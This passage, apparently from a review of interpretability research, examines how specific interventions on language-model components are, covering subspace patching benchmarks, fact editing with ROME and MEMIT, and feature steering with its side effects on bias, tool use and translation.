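If ordinary DAS, trained only to change the continent, found a subspace that left the language unchanged, that would be evidence that the network itself represents the two separately, because the training did not require it. When multi-task DAS succeeds, it shows only that at least one subspace can change the continent without changing the language. Huang and colleagues let the search use between 32 and 2,048 of the representation's 4,096 dimensions, which leaves many subspaces to choose from. Testing on new cities guards against memorised answers, but it does not show that the network normally uses the chosen subspace to represent continents. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, acknowledge that several subspaces may pass the same test, and that one may change the output through a mechanism unrelated to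 the fact it supposedly represents.

Failures are more informative than successes here. If a search rewarded for separating country from language still can't separate them, the two are probably entangled at that point in the network, at least for components made of directions.

The trade-off between efficacy and isolation also depends on the researcher's choices. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies multi-task DAS to the languages of cities and samples questions about language five times as often as questions about the other attributes. A different ratio could produce a subspace of the same network with more efficacy and less isolation, or the reverse.

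A more powerful search can exploit the test in new ways. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose both the subspace and the tokens at which to apply it. That network could have achieved perfect isolation without locating any fact, by making no change whenever the question concerned another attribute, so the team hid the relevant part of the question from it. They also penalised it for matching one token in the source sentence with several in the question. Without the penalty, it scored well when it could blend values from many tokens, but its solutions failed once each token could be matched with only one other.

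On Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 on the Disentangle score, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. However, for city names of three tokens, it usually took the value from the last token of one name and inserted it at the second-last token of the other. If a network stores a fact in one place, a researcher should be able to read it and change it in that same place. When Sun and colleagues built a version that treated the two sentences alike, the average fell to 76.9, barely above multi-task DAS, mostly because the score for verbs dropped from about 96 to 63. For cities, the restricted version scored slightly higher than the original, 84 against 82, so the result for cities is easier to trust.

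### Where the scores stand

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses RAVEL as one of eight tests for more than 200 SAEs. It replaces the 2024 study's classifier with a mask, a set of on/off switches trained to select which features to swap. Half of the mask's training examples reward changing the target attribute, and half reward leaving another attribute unchanged. The SAE features are still learned without labels, but they are now selected to change the target attribute without changing others, so the scores are not comparable with the 48.6 from 2024.

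Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features together, did best. As an upper reference, Karvonen and colleagues used labels to train a subspace and a mask together, and reached 0.87. They also found that SAEs with more than 400 features active at a time tended to score higher. Researchers usually prefer between 20 and 200 because such features are easier to interpret, so the SAEs that best separate facts may not be the most interpretable.

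*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for several kinds of interpretability method, includes a direct comparison with neurons. Half of its RAVEL questions are about the replaced attribute and half are about another, so a method that changes nothing again scores about 50%. The table shows each method's accuracy in its best layer.

| Component | Gemma 2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
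|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Selected neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole representation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

SAE features beat neurons by one point in two columns and lost to them by 2 to 9 points in the other four. So in this test, turning neurons into features did not make individual facts easier to change separately. A subspace trained for the purpose did better, as one would expect, since Mueller and colleagues trained it on the same measure they used to score it.

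The picture had changed little by late 2026. *C²R* (2026) describes a new way of training SAEs that reduces the absorption of general features by specific ones. The RAVEL scores remained about the same, so absorption was probably not the main obstacle to isolation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that, of SAEBench's three RAVEL scores, the one for leaving other attributes alone varied least when only the random seed changed. (It uses the name "disentangle" for this score, which Huang and colleagues call Iso.)

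In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis compared a new method with the ones in MIB. They trained a subspace to make the patched model reproduce the answers, right or wrong, that the same model gives about the other entity. The method did worse than DAS on RAVEL for every model and attribute they measured, but it beat the other methods in all but one comparison. They attribute the gap with DAS to the model's tendency to spread its probability over many possible answers to these questions.

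Muratore and Mathis's method can also be used to study how a model represents its mistakes. RAVEL can't be used for this because it keeps only facts that the model gets right. On school science questions, they looked at cases where the model had answered the source question wrongly. After patching, the model repeated the wrong answer in 85.9% of cases when the subspace was trained on the model's own answers, and in 72.1% when it was trained on the correct ones. A subspace trained on correct answers can therefore be a worse guide to what the model represents.

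### Rewriting a fact in the weights

An interchange intervention lasts for one run of the model. Correcting an outdated fact permanently requires changing the model's weights, which raises the same question of what else changes. The best-known editing method is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by Meng, Bau and colleagues. ROME changes one weight matrix so that, for example, a model that used to place the Eiffel Tower in Paris places it in Rome.

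Its successor MEMIT, which makes many edits at once, shows where side effects come from. Let W be the weight matrix, k the list of numbers that enters it when the model reads "Eiffel Tower", and m an output that would lead to the answer "Rome". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, explain that MEMIT and many related methods choose the change Δ that minimises

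|(W + Δ)k − m|² + λ Σ |Δk_j|²,

where the k_j come from unrelated text. The first term asks for an effective edit, and the second penalises side effects. In the simplest case, in which the k_j are spread evenly in all directions and scaled so that their spread is 1 in each, the effect on another subject is

Δk_j = [(k·k_j) / (|k|² + λ)] (m − Wk).

The edit does not affect a subject whose k_j is at right angles to k. A subject that resembles the Eiffel Tower, as the Louvre presumably does, also shifts partly towards Rome. Suppose |k| is 1 and k·k_j is 0.5 for the Louvre. With λ at 0.25, the Eiffel Tower gets 80% of the intended change and the Louvre gets 40%. With λ at 1, they get 50% and 25%. For a single edit, a larger penalty λ therefore weakens the edit and its side effect in the same proportion. Real text is not spread evenly across directions, and the method makes edits more specific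 by moving the change into directions that unrelated text seldom uses.

Meng and colleagues measured specificity by asking the edited model about such neighbours, which are other subjects with the same original answer. For a prompt such as "The Louvre is in", they counted a success if the model gave "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome". This test is easy to pass. If the probability of "Paris" fell from 90% to 10% while that of "Rome" rose from 1% to 9%, the edit would still count as perfectly specific. An edit that made the model answer "Berlin" would also pass, as long as "Paris" remained more probable than "Rome".

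Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues made the test harder in *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (2023) by stating the edited fact before the question, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". Models edited with ROME or MEMIT then often gave the new answer for the neighbour too, and their specificity scores fell sharply. A sentence about Rome can also mislead an unedited model, so the evidence for a side effect is the difference between the edited and unedited models on the same text. The team also recommended comparing the probabilities of all possible next words before and after the edit, which detects changes that comparing only two answers misses.

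Liu and colleagues show how much can go undetected. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of ten methods and then asked about neighbouring facts. Besides the original neighbour test, they counted how often the model's most probable next token stayed the same. These are the results for four of the methods, in percent:

| Method | Edit succeeded | Neighbour test passed | Most probable token unchanged |
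|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 61.2 |

MEMIT lowered the score on the neighbour test by only 1.6 points, but it changed the model's first choice on nearly a quarter of the questions. WISE and PMET look equally specific on the neighbour test, but PMET changed far more answers. WISE left most answers unchanged partly because most of its edits failed. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are easier to compare because their efficacy is similar, and AlphaEdit changed somewhat more answers.

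The results of the neighbour test also changed very little with the penalty on side effects. When Liu and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, λ, by a factor of 10,000, the share of neighbours that passed stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the share with an unchanged first choice ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%.

Another common test, which compares the edited model's answers with a list of correct ones, has different faults. On ZsRE, a widely used set of questions, the unedited model agreed with the listed answer only about a third of the time. Even when it disagreed, it predicted 37.6% of the listed answer's tokens correctly, because the test supplies the answer's preceding tokens before each prediction. Given "Massachusetts", a model can easily predict "Institute of Technology" without any information about where the person works.

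Liu and colleagues' measure is stricter, but it counts harmless changes as damage, such as beginning the answer with "the city of" instead of "Paris". It also covers only the start of the answer. A low score therefore shows that the edit disturbed the model, but not how many facts the model got wrong as a result.

Recent papers measure side effects in different ways. *MuEdit* (November 2026) still checks whether the edited model's top answers to unrelated questions match a fixed target. Confusingly, it uses "specificity" to mean the success of the edit itself. *SCAN* (2026) adds tests of general ability, such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions. These tests can reveal broad damage, but a model could pass them and still get a related fact wrong, such as the location of the Louvre.

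### Finding a fact does not show where to change it

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to choose where to edit. They added noise to the name of the subject until the model lost the answer, then restored the model's original internal values one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject had the strongest effect, so ROME edits the weights there.

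Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should succeed best in the layers with the strongest tracing effect for that fact. They found almost no such relationship. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing result did. The relationship stayed weak in most variants of the editing task. It was stronger in one designed to resemble tracing, but even there the tracing result explained little of the variation in edit success.

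These results are compatible because tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover the old answer. An edit can work at a different location, as long as it adds a signal that later layers use and that outweighs the old one. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited component originally held the fact.

The same problem affects "knowledge neurons". Dai, Dong and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for neurons in BERT that made a particular fact less probable when suppressed and more probable when amplified. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues used the same kind of search and found neurons that affected grammar in much the same way, such as the choice between "this" and "these", so the method is not specific to factual knowledge.

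Niu and colleagues also argued that a real change of knowledge should hold when the question is reworded or reversed. For example, a model edited to say that Rome is the capital of Canada should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. Existing edits did poorly on such tests. They concluded that the neurons store patterns in the words the model produces, and that calling these patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

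### Side effect or consequence

An edit that changes nothing except its target can also be a failure. If Paris is in Japan, it is in Asia, and a model that still places it in Europe contradicts itself. Cohen, Biran and colleagues call such required changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024). Their tests, which *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still uses, cover both kinds of fact. For the edit "Paris is in Japan", they would include:

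- **Logical consequences:** the continent should become Asia.
- **Combinations of facts:** the currency of the country that contains Paris should become the yen.
- **Other names:** the City of Light should also be in Japan.
- **Independent facts:** the population of Paris should stay the same.

Another test checks whether adding one correct answer to a question preserves the others. For example, adding a brother to someone's family should not delete the sisters. Cohen and colleagues found that the leading editing methods often failed to make the required changes to related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any method that altered the weights.

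RAVEL counts these consequences as errors. Suppose a researcher changes the country of Paris to Japan and the model adjusts every fact that depends on it. The continent and time zone would change, and so would the latitude and longitude, because no part of Japan has the coordinates of Paris. Only the language could stay the same, so Iso would be 1/5 and Disentangle would be at most 0.6. The multi-task subspace for "country" had an average Iso of 82.7%, so changing it must often have given a city a new country but left its old coordinates or time zone.

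Suppose an edit makes a network place Paris in Japan but leaves its other answers about the city unchanged. This is a reasonable result for a study of where the network represents each fact, since it shows that someone can change the country without the rest, but a bad one for an editor who wants a consistent model. Researchers can avoid confusing the two aims by listing beforehand which answers must change, which must stay the same, and which the edit leaves open. The language spoken in Paris belongs in the third group, because its people would still speak French if the city moved to Japan tomorrow, but would presumably speak Japanese if it had always been there.

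Replacing each of two related facts in turn can help show why they change together. If a network computes a city's language from its country, replacing the country should change the language, but replacing the language should not change the country. If both facts share a component, each replacement should change both. Huang and colleagues found that the subspace for country affected language and the subspace for language affected country, which suggests a shared component. Researchers could run the same test on a sentiment neuron that also affects emotional tone by finding a component for tone and checking whether replacing it changes the sentiment.

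## What else changes when one component is turned up

Unlike patching, steering can push a component further than any real text would, as Radford and colleagues did when they held the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1. Stronger steering usually changes the target behaviour more, but it also causes more side effects, so results on side effects are hard to interpret without knowing the steering strength.

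### Adding to a value and fixing it

Let d be a feature's direction, with length 1, and let z be the feature's current value. Researchers usually steer by adding a constant,

h′ = h + αd,

or by fixing the feature at a chosen value v,

h′ = h + (v − z)d.

Suppose a sentiment feature has the values 0, 2 and 5 on three passages of a review. Adding 4 to each gives 4, 6 and 9, so the passages still differ. Fixing the feature at 4 lowers the third value and erases the differences, so later layers can't use the feature to tell praise from complaint. Fixing the feature this way may make the model worse at judging reviews even if the feature is perfectly specific to sentiment.

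Either method also affects directions that overlap with d. If a later layer reads some other property along a direction e, adding αd changes that reading by α(d·e). For example, if d·e is 0.3, an α of 10 changes the reading by 3. Because the rest of the network is not linear, side effects need not grow in proportion to efficacy. A side effect can stay small over a wide range of strengths and then grow suddenly, so a test at one strength is not enough.

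### The dose curve

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) turned up a feature connected with hair in the language model Gemma 2 while it continued a sentence beginning "She saw". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes and didn't mention hair. At moderate strength, it described a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, it repeated the word "hair" until it reached the length limit.

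Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, measured a full curve for the model Qwen3 4B. They looked for a direction that would stop the model from calling a tool, such as a calculator or search engine, on questions that a benchmark labels as answerable without one. They steered only where a classifier predicted a needless call. They built the random direction from randomly chosen neurons, with the same number in each layer. All figures except the strengths are percentages.

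| Strength | Needless calls, chosen direction | Needless calls, random direction | Questions answered correctly | Empty or repetitive output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | – | 80.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 75.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 69.4 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 59.9 | 79.6 | 76.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 42.9 | 79.6 | 72.9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 35.8 | 81.2 | 69.1 | 2.4 |

Up to a strength of 0.4, the direction seems to do no harm, but it also has little benefit. Most of the benefit and most of the harm come between 0.4 and 0.7, where needless calls fall by 34 points and accuracy by 11. The text starts to break down only at the last step. Accuracy falls partly because the model had answered some of these questions correctly only with the tool's help. The benchmark labelled those calls needless, but a model of this size needed them.

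The same experiments show why directions should be compared at equal efficacy. Ke and colleagues built another direction from a different collection of prompts and tested it on the same benchmark. At a strength of 0.4, the new direction removed 18.5 points more needless calls than its random control did, while the original direction managed only 9.9. At a strength of 0.5, however, the original removed 19.7 points and lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, compared with the 3.8 points of accuracy lost with the new direction at 0.4. The two directions are nearly indistinguishable when their efficacy is roughly equal.

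Sometimes this comparison isn't possible. The random direction in the table has almost no effect at any strength tested, so we can't tell from these figures how much damage it would do if it worked as well as the chosen direction.

### A bridge and 29 features for social bias

In the best-known steering demonstration, in May 2024, Anthropic turned up a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The public could chat with the resulting model, which kept bringing the conversation back to the bridge. This showed that the feature had a strong effect, but the demonstration did not measure whether the model had also become worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic, or had started to talk more about other bridges.

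Later that year, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) looked for such side effects in 29 features of the same model, most of them related to social bias or political views. The team steered each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and tested the model's knowledge with MMLU exam questions and a set of questions about medical research. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that range.

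In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while they turned up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, some completions used "he" and others used "she". At a steering strength of 5, the completion used "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it was about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

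Side effects that neither knowledge test could have detected also appeared inside the safe range. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature that responded to worries about immigrants taking jobs changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points.

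A model may associate these two opinions because the people who wrote its training text often held both. In that case, other ways of changing one opinion should change the other too. Durmus and colleagues tested this with prompts that told the model what to believe about abortion. The table compares the effects of opposite prompts with those of opposite settings of the feature, in percentage points.

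| Change | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature, from −5 to 5 | +50 | +22 |
| Prompt, from "generally" for to "generally" against abortion rights | +70 | +35 |
| Prompt, from "strongly" for to "strongly" against abortion rights | +55 | +8 |

Relative to their efficacy, the "generally" prompts had about as large a side effect as the feature, which suggests that the entanglement lies in the model's opinions and not only in this feature. But the "strongly" prompts had slightly more efficacy than the feature with about a third of the side effect, which suggests that the entanglement is specific to the feature. One prompt for each position and ten sampled answers per question are too little data to tell which is right. Anthropic also didn't steer random features for comparison, so we don't know whether 22 points is a large change for steering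 of this strength.

Two features had broad effects that the team welcomed. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" or "neutrality and impartiality" tended to lower the bias scores in all nine categories of the test, although the neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy on it. Such a feature could help make a model less biased, but it would be poor evidence that one component controls one bias.

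### Features that read and features that write

The gender feature was active when a text discussed gender bias, and turning it up increased the measured bias. Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active do not reliably predict its effects. Arad and colleagues suggest as an explanation that many features mainly respond to what the model has read (input features), while others mainly influence what it writes next (output features).

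Their scores for the two roles use the logit lens, a method that multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output weights to find which tokens the feature would promote if it acted on the output directly. They keep the top 20 tokens. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that also appear in this list. For the output score, they turn the feature up sharply while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the model's vocabulary contains V tokens, the score is the change that steering causes in

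(1 − r/V) × p.

The hair feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Another feature, which responded to the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005. At high strength, it made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature apparently represented what the model had just read, and later layers processed that information as usual. A "positive sentiment" feature of this kind might make a model behave as though it had just read a positive review, without making its next sentence any kinder.

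Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and near zero in the last third, where output scores rose. Both scores were low in the middle, and few features scored highly on both. Descriptions based on what activates a feature are therefore likely to be poor guides to steering, especially in the later layers where steering works best.

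Choosing features by output score helped. On a benchmark that rates how well steered text expresses a concept, follows instructions and reads fluently, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier SAE results. Part of that came from a different starting point, because their own features already scored higher before any selection:

| Layer of Gemma 2 9B | Earlier SAE result | Their SAEs, all features | Their SAEs, output score of at least 0.1 | Prompting |
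|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 1.072 |

The gain over unselected features was 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The output score also measures only efficacy, so a feature that makes "hair" probable gets the same score whether or not it makes the model worse at everything else.

If responding to a concept and producing it are separate roles, more interpretable features won't necessarily be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE on how well a language model could predict its features' activity from written descriptions, and on how well its features steered. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also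 steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent or slightly negative among those with more than 500 features active at a time. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. Steering with these features worked 52.5% better on average than steering with features chosen by output score, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. These results show that a good description is weak evidence of control, but they are averages over whole SAEs, so a well-described feature may still steer better than a poorly described one in the same SAE.

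*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by how closely their activity follows a behaviour also makes steering worse than it needs to be. In its experiments, features whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. A "sentiment feature" may therefore be one of several that steer about as well, and the others would be good features to test it against.

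### Three kinds of specificity

Most steering studies check, at best, whether the model still writes fluently and passes general exams. Goyal and Daumé argue that this misses the side effects that matter most, and they separate three kinds of specificity:

- **General specificity** is the preservation of fluency and unrelated abilities. They measure it with perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
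- **Control specificity** is the preservation of a behaviour closely related to the target, under ordinary conditions.
- **Robust specificity** is the preservation of that same related behaviour when the inputs become misleading or hostile.

One of the two cases concerns questions that come with a passage of text. Language models sometimes ignore the passage and answer from memory, which is a problem if the passage is more up to date. The target behaviour is to follow the passage when it contradicts the model's memory. For example, one question asks who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The correct answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks, but an altered passage names the Duke Blue Devils, so a model that follows it should answer "Duke".

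The control behaviour is answering "Arkansas" without a passage. For the robustness test, Goyal and Daumé give the model a true but irrelevant passage saying that the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996. The model should still answer "Arkansas".

They tested five methods on four instruction-tuned models, with 256 training examples for each method and 500 queries per test. Two of the methods, mean differences and linear probes, work much as they did in Tigges and colleagues' search for a sentiment direction. The third adjusts a direction until adding it makes the desired answers as probable as possible, and the fourth, ReFT-r1, combines that aim with a probe's. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, starts with a target direction f and a control direction c of length 1, and computes

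w = f − λ(c·f)c.

When λ is 1, w is at right angles to c, so changing the activations along w doesn't change their position along c. This method removes w from the activations, while each of the other methods adds its direction to them.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before steering and the range across the five methods after steering, calculated from the changes that Goyal and Daumé report. In the first column of results, "correct" means following the altered passage.

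| Model | Altered passage | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52–57 | 49 → 43–52 | 46 → 21–25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55 → 76–82 | 42 → 39–47 | 25 → 1–8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 60–67 | 32 → 25–32 | 22 → 4–8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 63–69 | 18 → 14–20 | 14 → 1–4 |

Every method made every model follow the altered passage more often. Without a passage, the models did about as well as before, although a test of 500 queries can easily miss a loss of a few points. With an irrelevant passage, accuracy fell sharply, and three of the four models got almost no answers right.

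The steered models seem to have learned to take the answer from the passage even when it isn't there. The test without a passage could not detect this because it gave the models nothing to copy. It was also easy to pass, because the training examples for these directions included questions without a passage, paired with the original answers. The directions preserved the related behaviour that their training had rewarded but damaged the one it had left out. In the other case, which aimed to reduce unnecessary refusals, related safeguards held in ordinary tests but weakened under adversarial prompts.

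General abilities mostly remained intact. In 18 of the 20 combinations of method and model in the passage experiment, MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 5 points. Both exceptions involved the method that directly maximises the probability of the desired answers. With that method, Llama 3.1 8B lost 27 points on MMLU and 17 on the mathematics problems.

Goyal and Daumé compared these methods with one another and with the unsteered model, but not with random directions or other alternatives at equal efficacy. All five methods also learned from the same kind of examples. The results show that these interventions are not specific, but they don't show whether a better direction exists, or whether anything that makes a model rely on its passage will also make it easier to mislead. For a claim about sentiment, the equivalent robustness test might use reviews that quote someone else's opinion. A direction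 that seems to make a model adopt the reviewer's view could actually make it adopt any view the text mentions.

### Rival components for the use of tools

Ke and colleagues compared their component with a matched control made from random neurons. In each of six models, they chose the 3% of neurons that contributed most to their layers' output on prompts where the model handled tools wrongly, and the 3% that contributed most where it handled them correctly. They used these neurons to build one direction per layer, pointing from the average activity in the wrong cases to the average in the correct ones. For the control, they picked the same number of neurons from each layer at random and built directions in the same way.

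The chosen and random neurons predicted needless tool calls about equally well. Both were almost perfect in most models, and their AUCs differed by at most 0.011. Their effects differed more under steering. When the prompt offered no tool, steering along the chosen directions reduced calls to non-existent tools by 79% to 95% in the four Qwen models, while the effect of random directions ranged from a 43% reduction to a 9% increase. Steering the most predictive neurons, those the classifier weighted most heavily, did not clearly beat the controls.

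This establishes a difference in efficacy. The nearest control behaviour is calling a tool when the task does need one, and here the chosen directions look less impressive. These are the results for Qwen3 4B at a strength of 0.2, in percent:

| Intervention | Needless calls | Correct calls when a tool is needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 75.6 |
| Chosen neurons, every prompt | 0.6 | 51.1 |
| Random neurons, every prompt (average of five draws) | 16.7 | 68.0 |
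| Chosen neurons, only where a classifier predicts a mistake | 3.4 | 91.1 |
| Random direction, only where a classifier predicts a mistake | 5.6 | 80.0 |

Changing the chosen neurons on every prompt reduced needless calls by 26.5 points and correct calls by 24.5 points, a loss of 0.92 points for each point of benefit. Changing random neurons reduced them by 10.4 and 7.6 points, a ratio of 0.73. The difference between the ratios may be due to chance, because the results varied widely between random draws and only 45 prompts tested the correct calls. But nothing here suggests that the chosen neurons are more specific to needless calls than random ones. The chosen neurons seem to control how readily the model calls any tool, as Ke and colleagues recognise.

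The specificity in the last two rows comes largely from the classifier. The system steers the model away from a tool call only when the classifier predicts a needless one, and towards a call only when it predicts that the model will miss a necessary one. Even a random steering direction did well on this model when the classifier selected the prompts, but it failed on Llama and Gemma. Across all six models, the full system reduced needless calls from 13.1% to 2.6% and raised correct calls from 68.9% to 83.1%.

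For abilities unrelated to tools, Ke and colleagues checked only for collapsed output, meaning responses that were empty or in which fewer than 35% of the words were distinct. A model could pass this check and still have lost much of its grammar or general knowledge.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, make a stronger claim about a smaller component. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so that one set of features describes both. They trained theirs on the language model Qwen 2.5 3B and a version of it that had learned to call tools through reinforcement learning. Some features were reserved for each model, and the two shared the rest. They turned up features in the tool-trained model and measured, in percentage points, how much more often it named a suitable tool.

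| Source of the features | Gain from one feature | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the tool-trained model | 65.0 | 65.0, with 1 feature |
| Shared by both models | 32.5 | 62.5, with 38 features |
| Ordinary crosscoder without reserved features | 47.5 | 70.0, with 33 features |

Other methods needed dozens of features to match the effect of the single reserved feature. The evidence that it beats their best single features is weaker, because each figure is based on 40 prompts. The 95% interval is 48 to 82 points for the reserved feature and 27 to 68 for the single feature from the ordinary crosscoder. Shportko and colleagues also report each feature's result at the best of several strengths, and did not repeat the best results on new prompts. Features reserved for the other model had no effect, but the design guarantees this, so it is not evidence of specificity.

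The team also raised the tool-trained model's success rate from 19% to an average of 50.1% without turning anything up, by encoding its activations with a crosscoder and decoding them again. All 48 crosscoders they trained raised the rate. An intervention that targets no particular feature can therefore produce a large gain.

The feature may control whether the model calls a tool at all, needed or not, because it responds mainly to the formatting that surrounds tool calls. In Shportko and colleagues' own example of success, the prompt listed several tools for handling lists and text, but the model could not tell what the user wanted and asked for more details. With the feature turned up, the model invented a user request to split a list of numbers, then called the right tool for that request. The scoring counted this as an improvement. Testing whether the feature triggers unneeded calls would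 have required prompts that need no tool, which Ke and colleagues included. Shportko and colleagues also tested no unrelated ability. At the highest strength, turning up 33 features of the ordinary crosscoder eliminated the entire gain.

### Why general abilities survive in some studies and not in others

Goyal and Daumé's directions did little damage to general abilities, as did Anthropic's 29 features at moderate strengths. But when O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues turned up a refusal feature in the small language model Phi-3 Mini, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the model refused more safe prompts and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning.

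Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, also report a large loss. They looked for features that were active in only one of six languages and used them to choose which language a model translated an English sentence into. The prompt asked for a translation but did not name the language. The results are averages over three models and five languages. BLEU measures how closely the output matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

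| Method | Output in the right language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the language in the prompt | 97% | 32.1 |
| Steering with one SAE feature | 93% | 11.8 |
| Steering with language neurons | 25% | 5.9 |

The SAE feature was far more effective than the neurons, but its BLEU score was almost two thirds lower than that of prompting. Zwirner and colleagues read the output and found that most of the translations were right, but that the steered models kept writing after finishing them. One model added a long string of repeated digits, and another began to translate a new sentence of its own.

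Extra text after the translation could alone explain the size of the loss. Zwirner and colleagues scored the first 128 tokens of the output, and BLEU depends on the share of the output that matches the reference. If a model writes a 40-token translation and then 88 tokens of rubbish, at most 40/128, or 31%, of its output can match. Multiplying the prompted score of 32.1 by 31% gives about 10, close to the 11.8 they observed.

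In a second task, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about an English passage in German, Spanish or Chinese, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct. Among answers in the right language, the steered model was correct 4 to 7 percentage points less often than the prompted one. With only 100 questions per language, and as few as 20 answers in the right language, differences of this size could be due to chance. Using the prompt and the feature together gave the right language in 84% to 96% of answers, more than either did alone, with similar accuracy. So there is much clearer evidence that the feature disrupted the model's ability to stop than that it disrupted its ability to translate or answer questions.

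The choice of test therefore explains part of the disagreement. A multiple-choice exam needs only a short answer, so it cannot detect that a model fails to stop writing when it should. In Goyal and Daumé's passage experiment, ReFT-r1 raised the perplexity of Qwen's writing from about 4 to 15, but Qwen's MMLU score rose by a point, so the exam alone would have shown no damage.

The number of tokens steered probably matters too. Goyal and Daumé steered at one layer and token position, partly because they expected this to disturb the model least. Ke and colleagues steered at the last token of the prompt and the first five tokens of the answer. Steering throughout the answer has more opportunity to interfere with its ending. But Anthropic steered both the whole prompt and the answer and still found a safe range, so steering many tokens need not ruin exam scores if the steering is weak enough.

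Steering strength may also explain these results. Goyal and Daumé chose the strength that best balanced the target against the control behaviour, which favours settings that do little harm. Anthropic's features also lowered exam scores once the strength went beyond 5. Strength explains less of the language result, because weaker steering would not have produced better translations. Halving the strength sharply reduced both the share of output in the right language and the BLEU score, while raising it by half increased the share substantially and the BLEU score slightly.

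These studies don't establish whether using SAE features caused the losses. Both studies with clear losses used SAE features, while Goyal and Daumé used directions learned from labelled examples. But Anthropic's study also used SAE features and was not one of the two, and one of the label-trained directions lowered Llama's MMLU score by 27 points. The studies also differ in model, target behaviour and test, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the component. Isolating it would require an SAE feature and a label-trained direction for the same behaviour in the same model, steered at the same positions and with equal effect on that behaviour, and tests that include long free-form answers as well as exams.

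## Side effects measured across many behaviours at once

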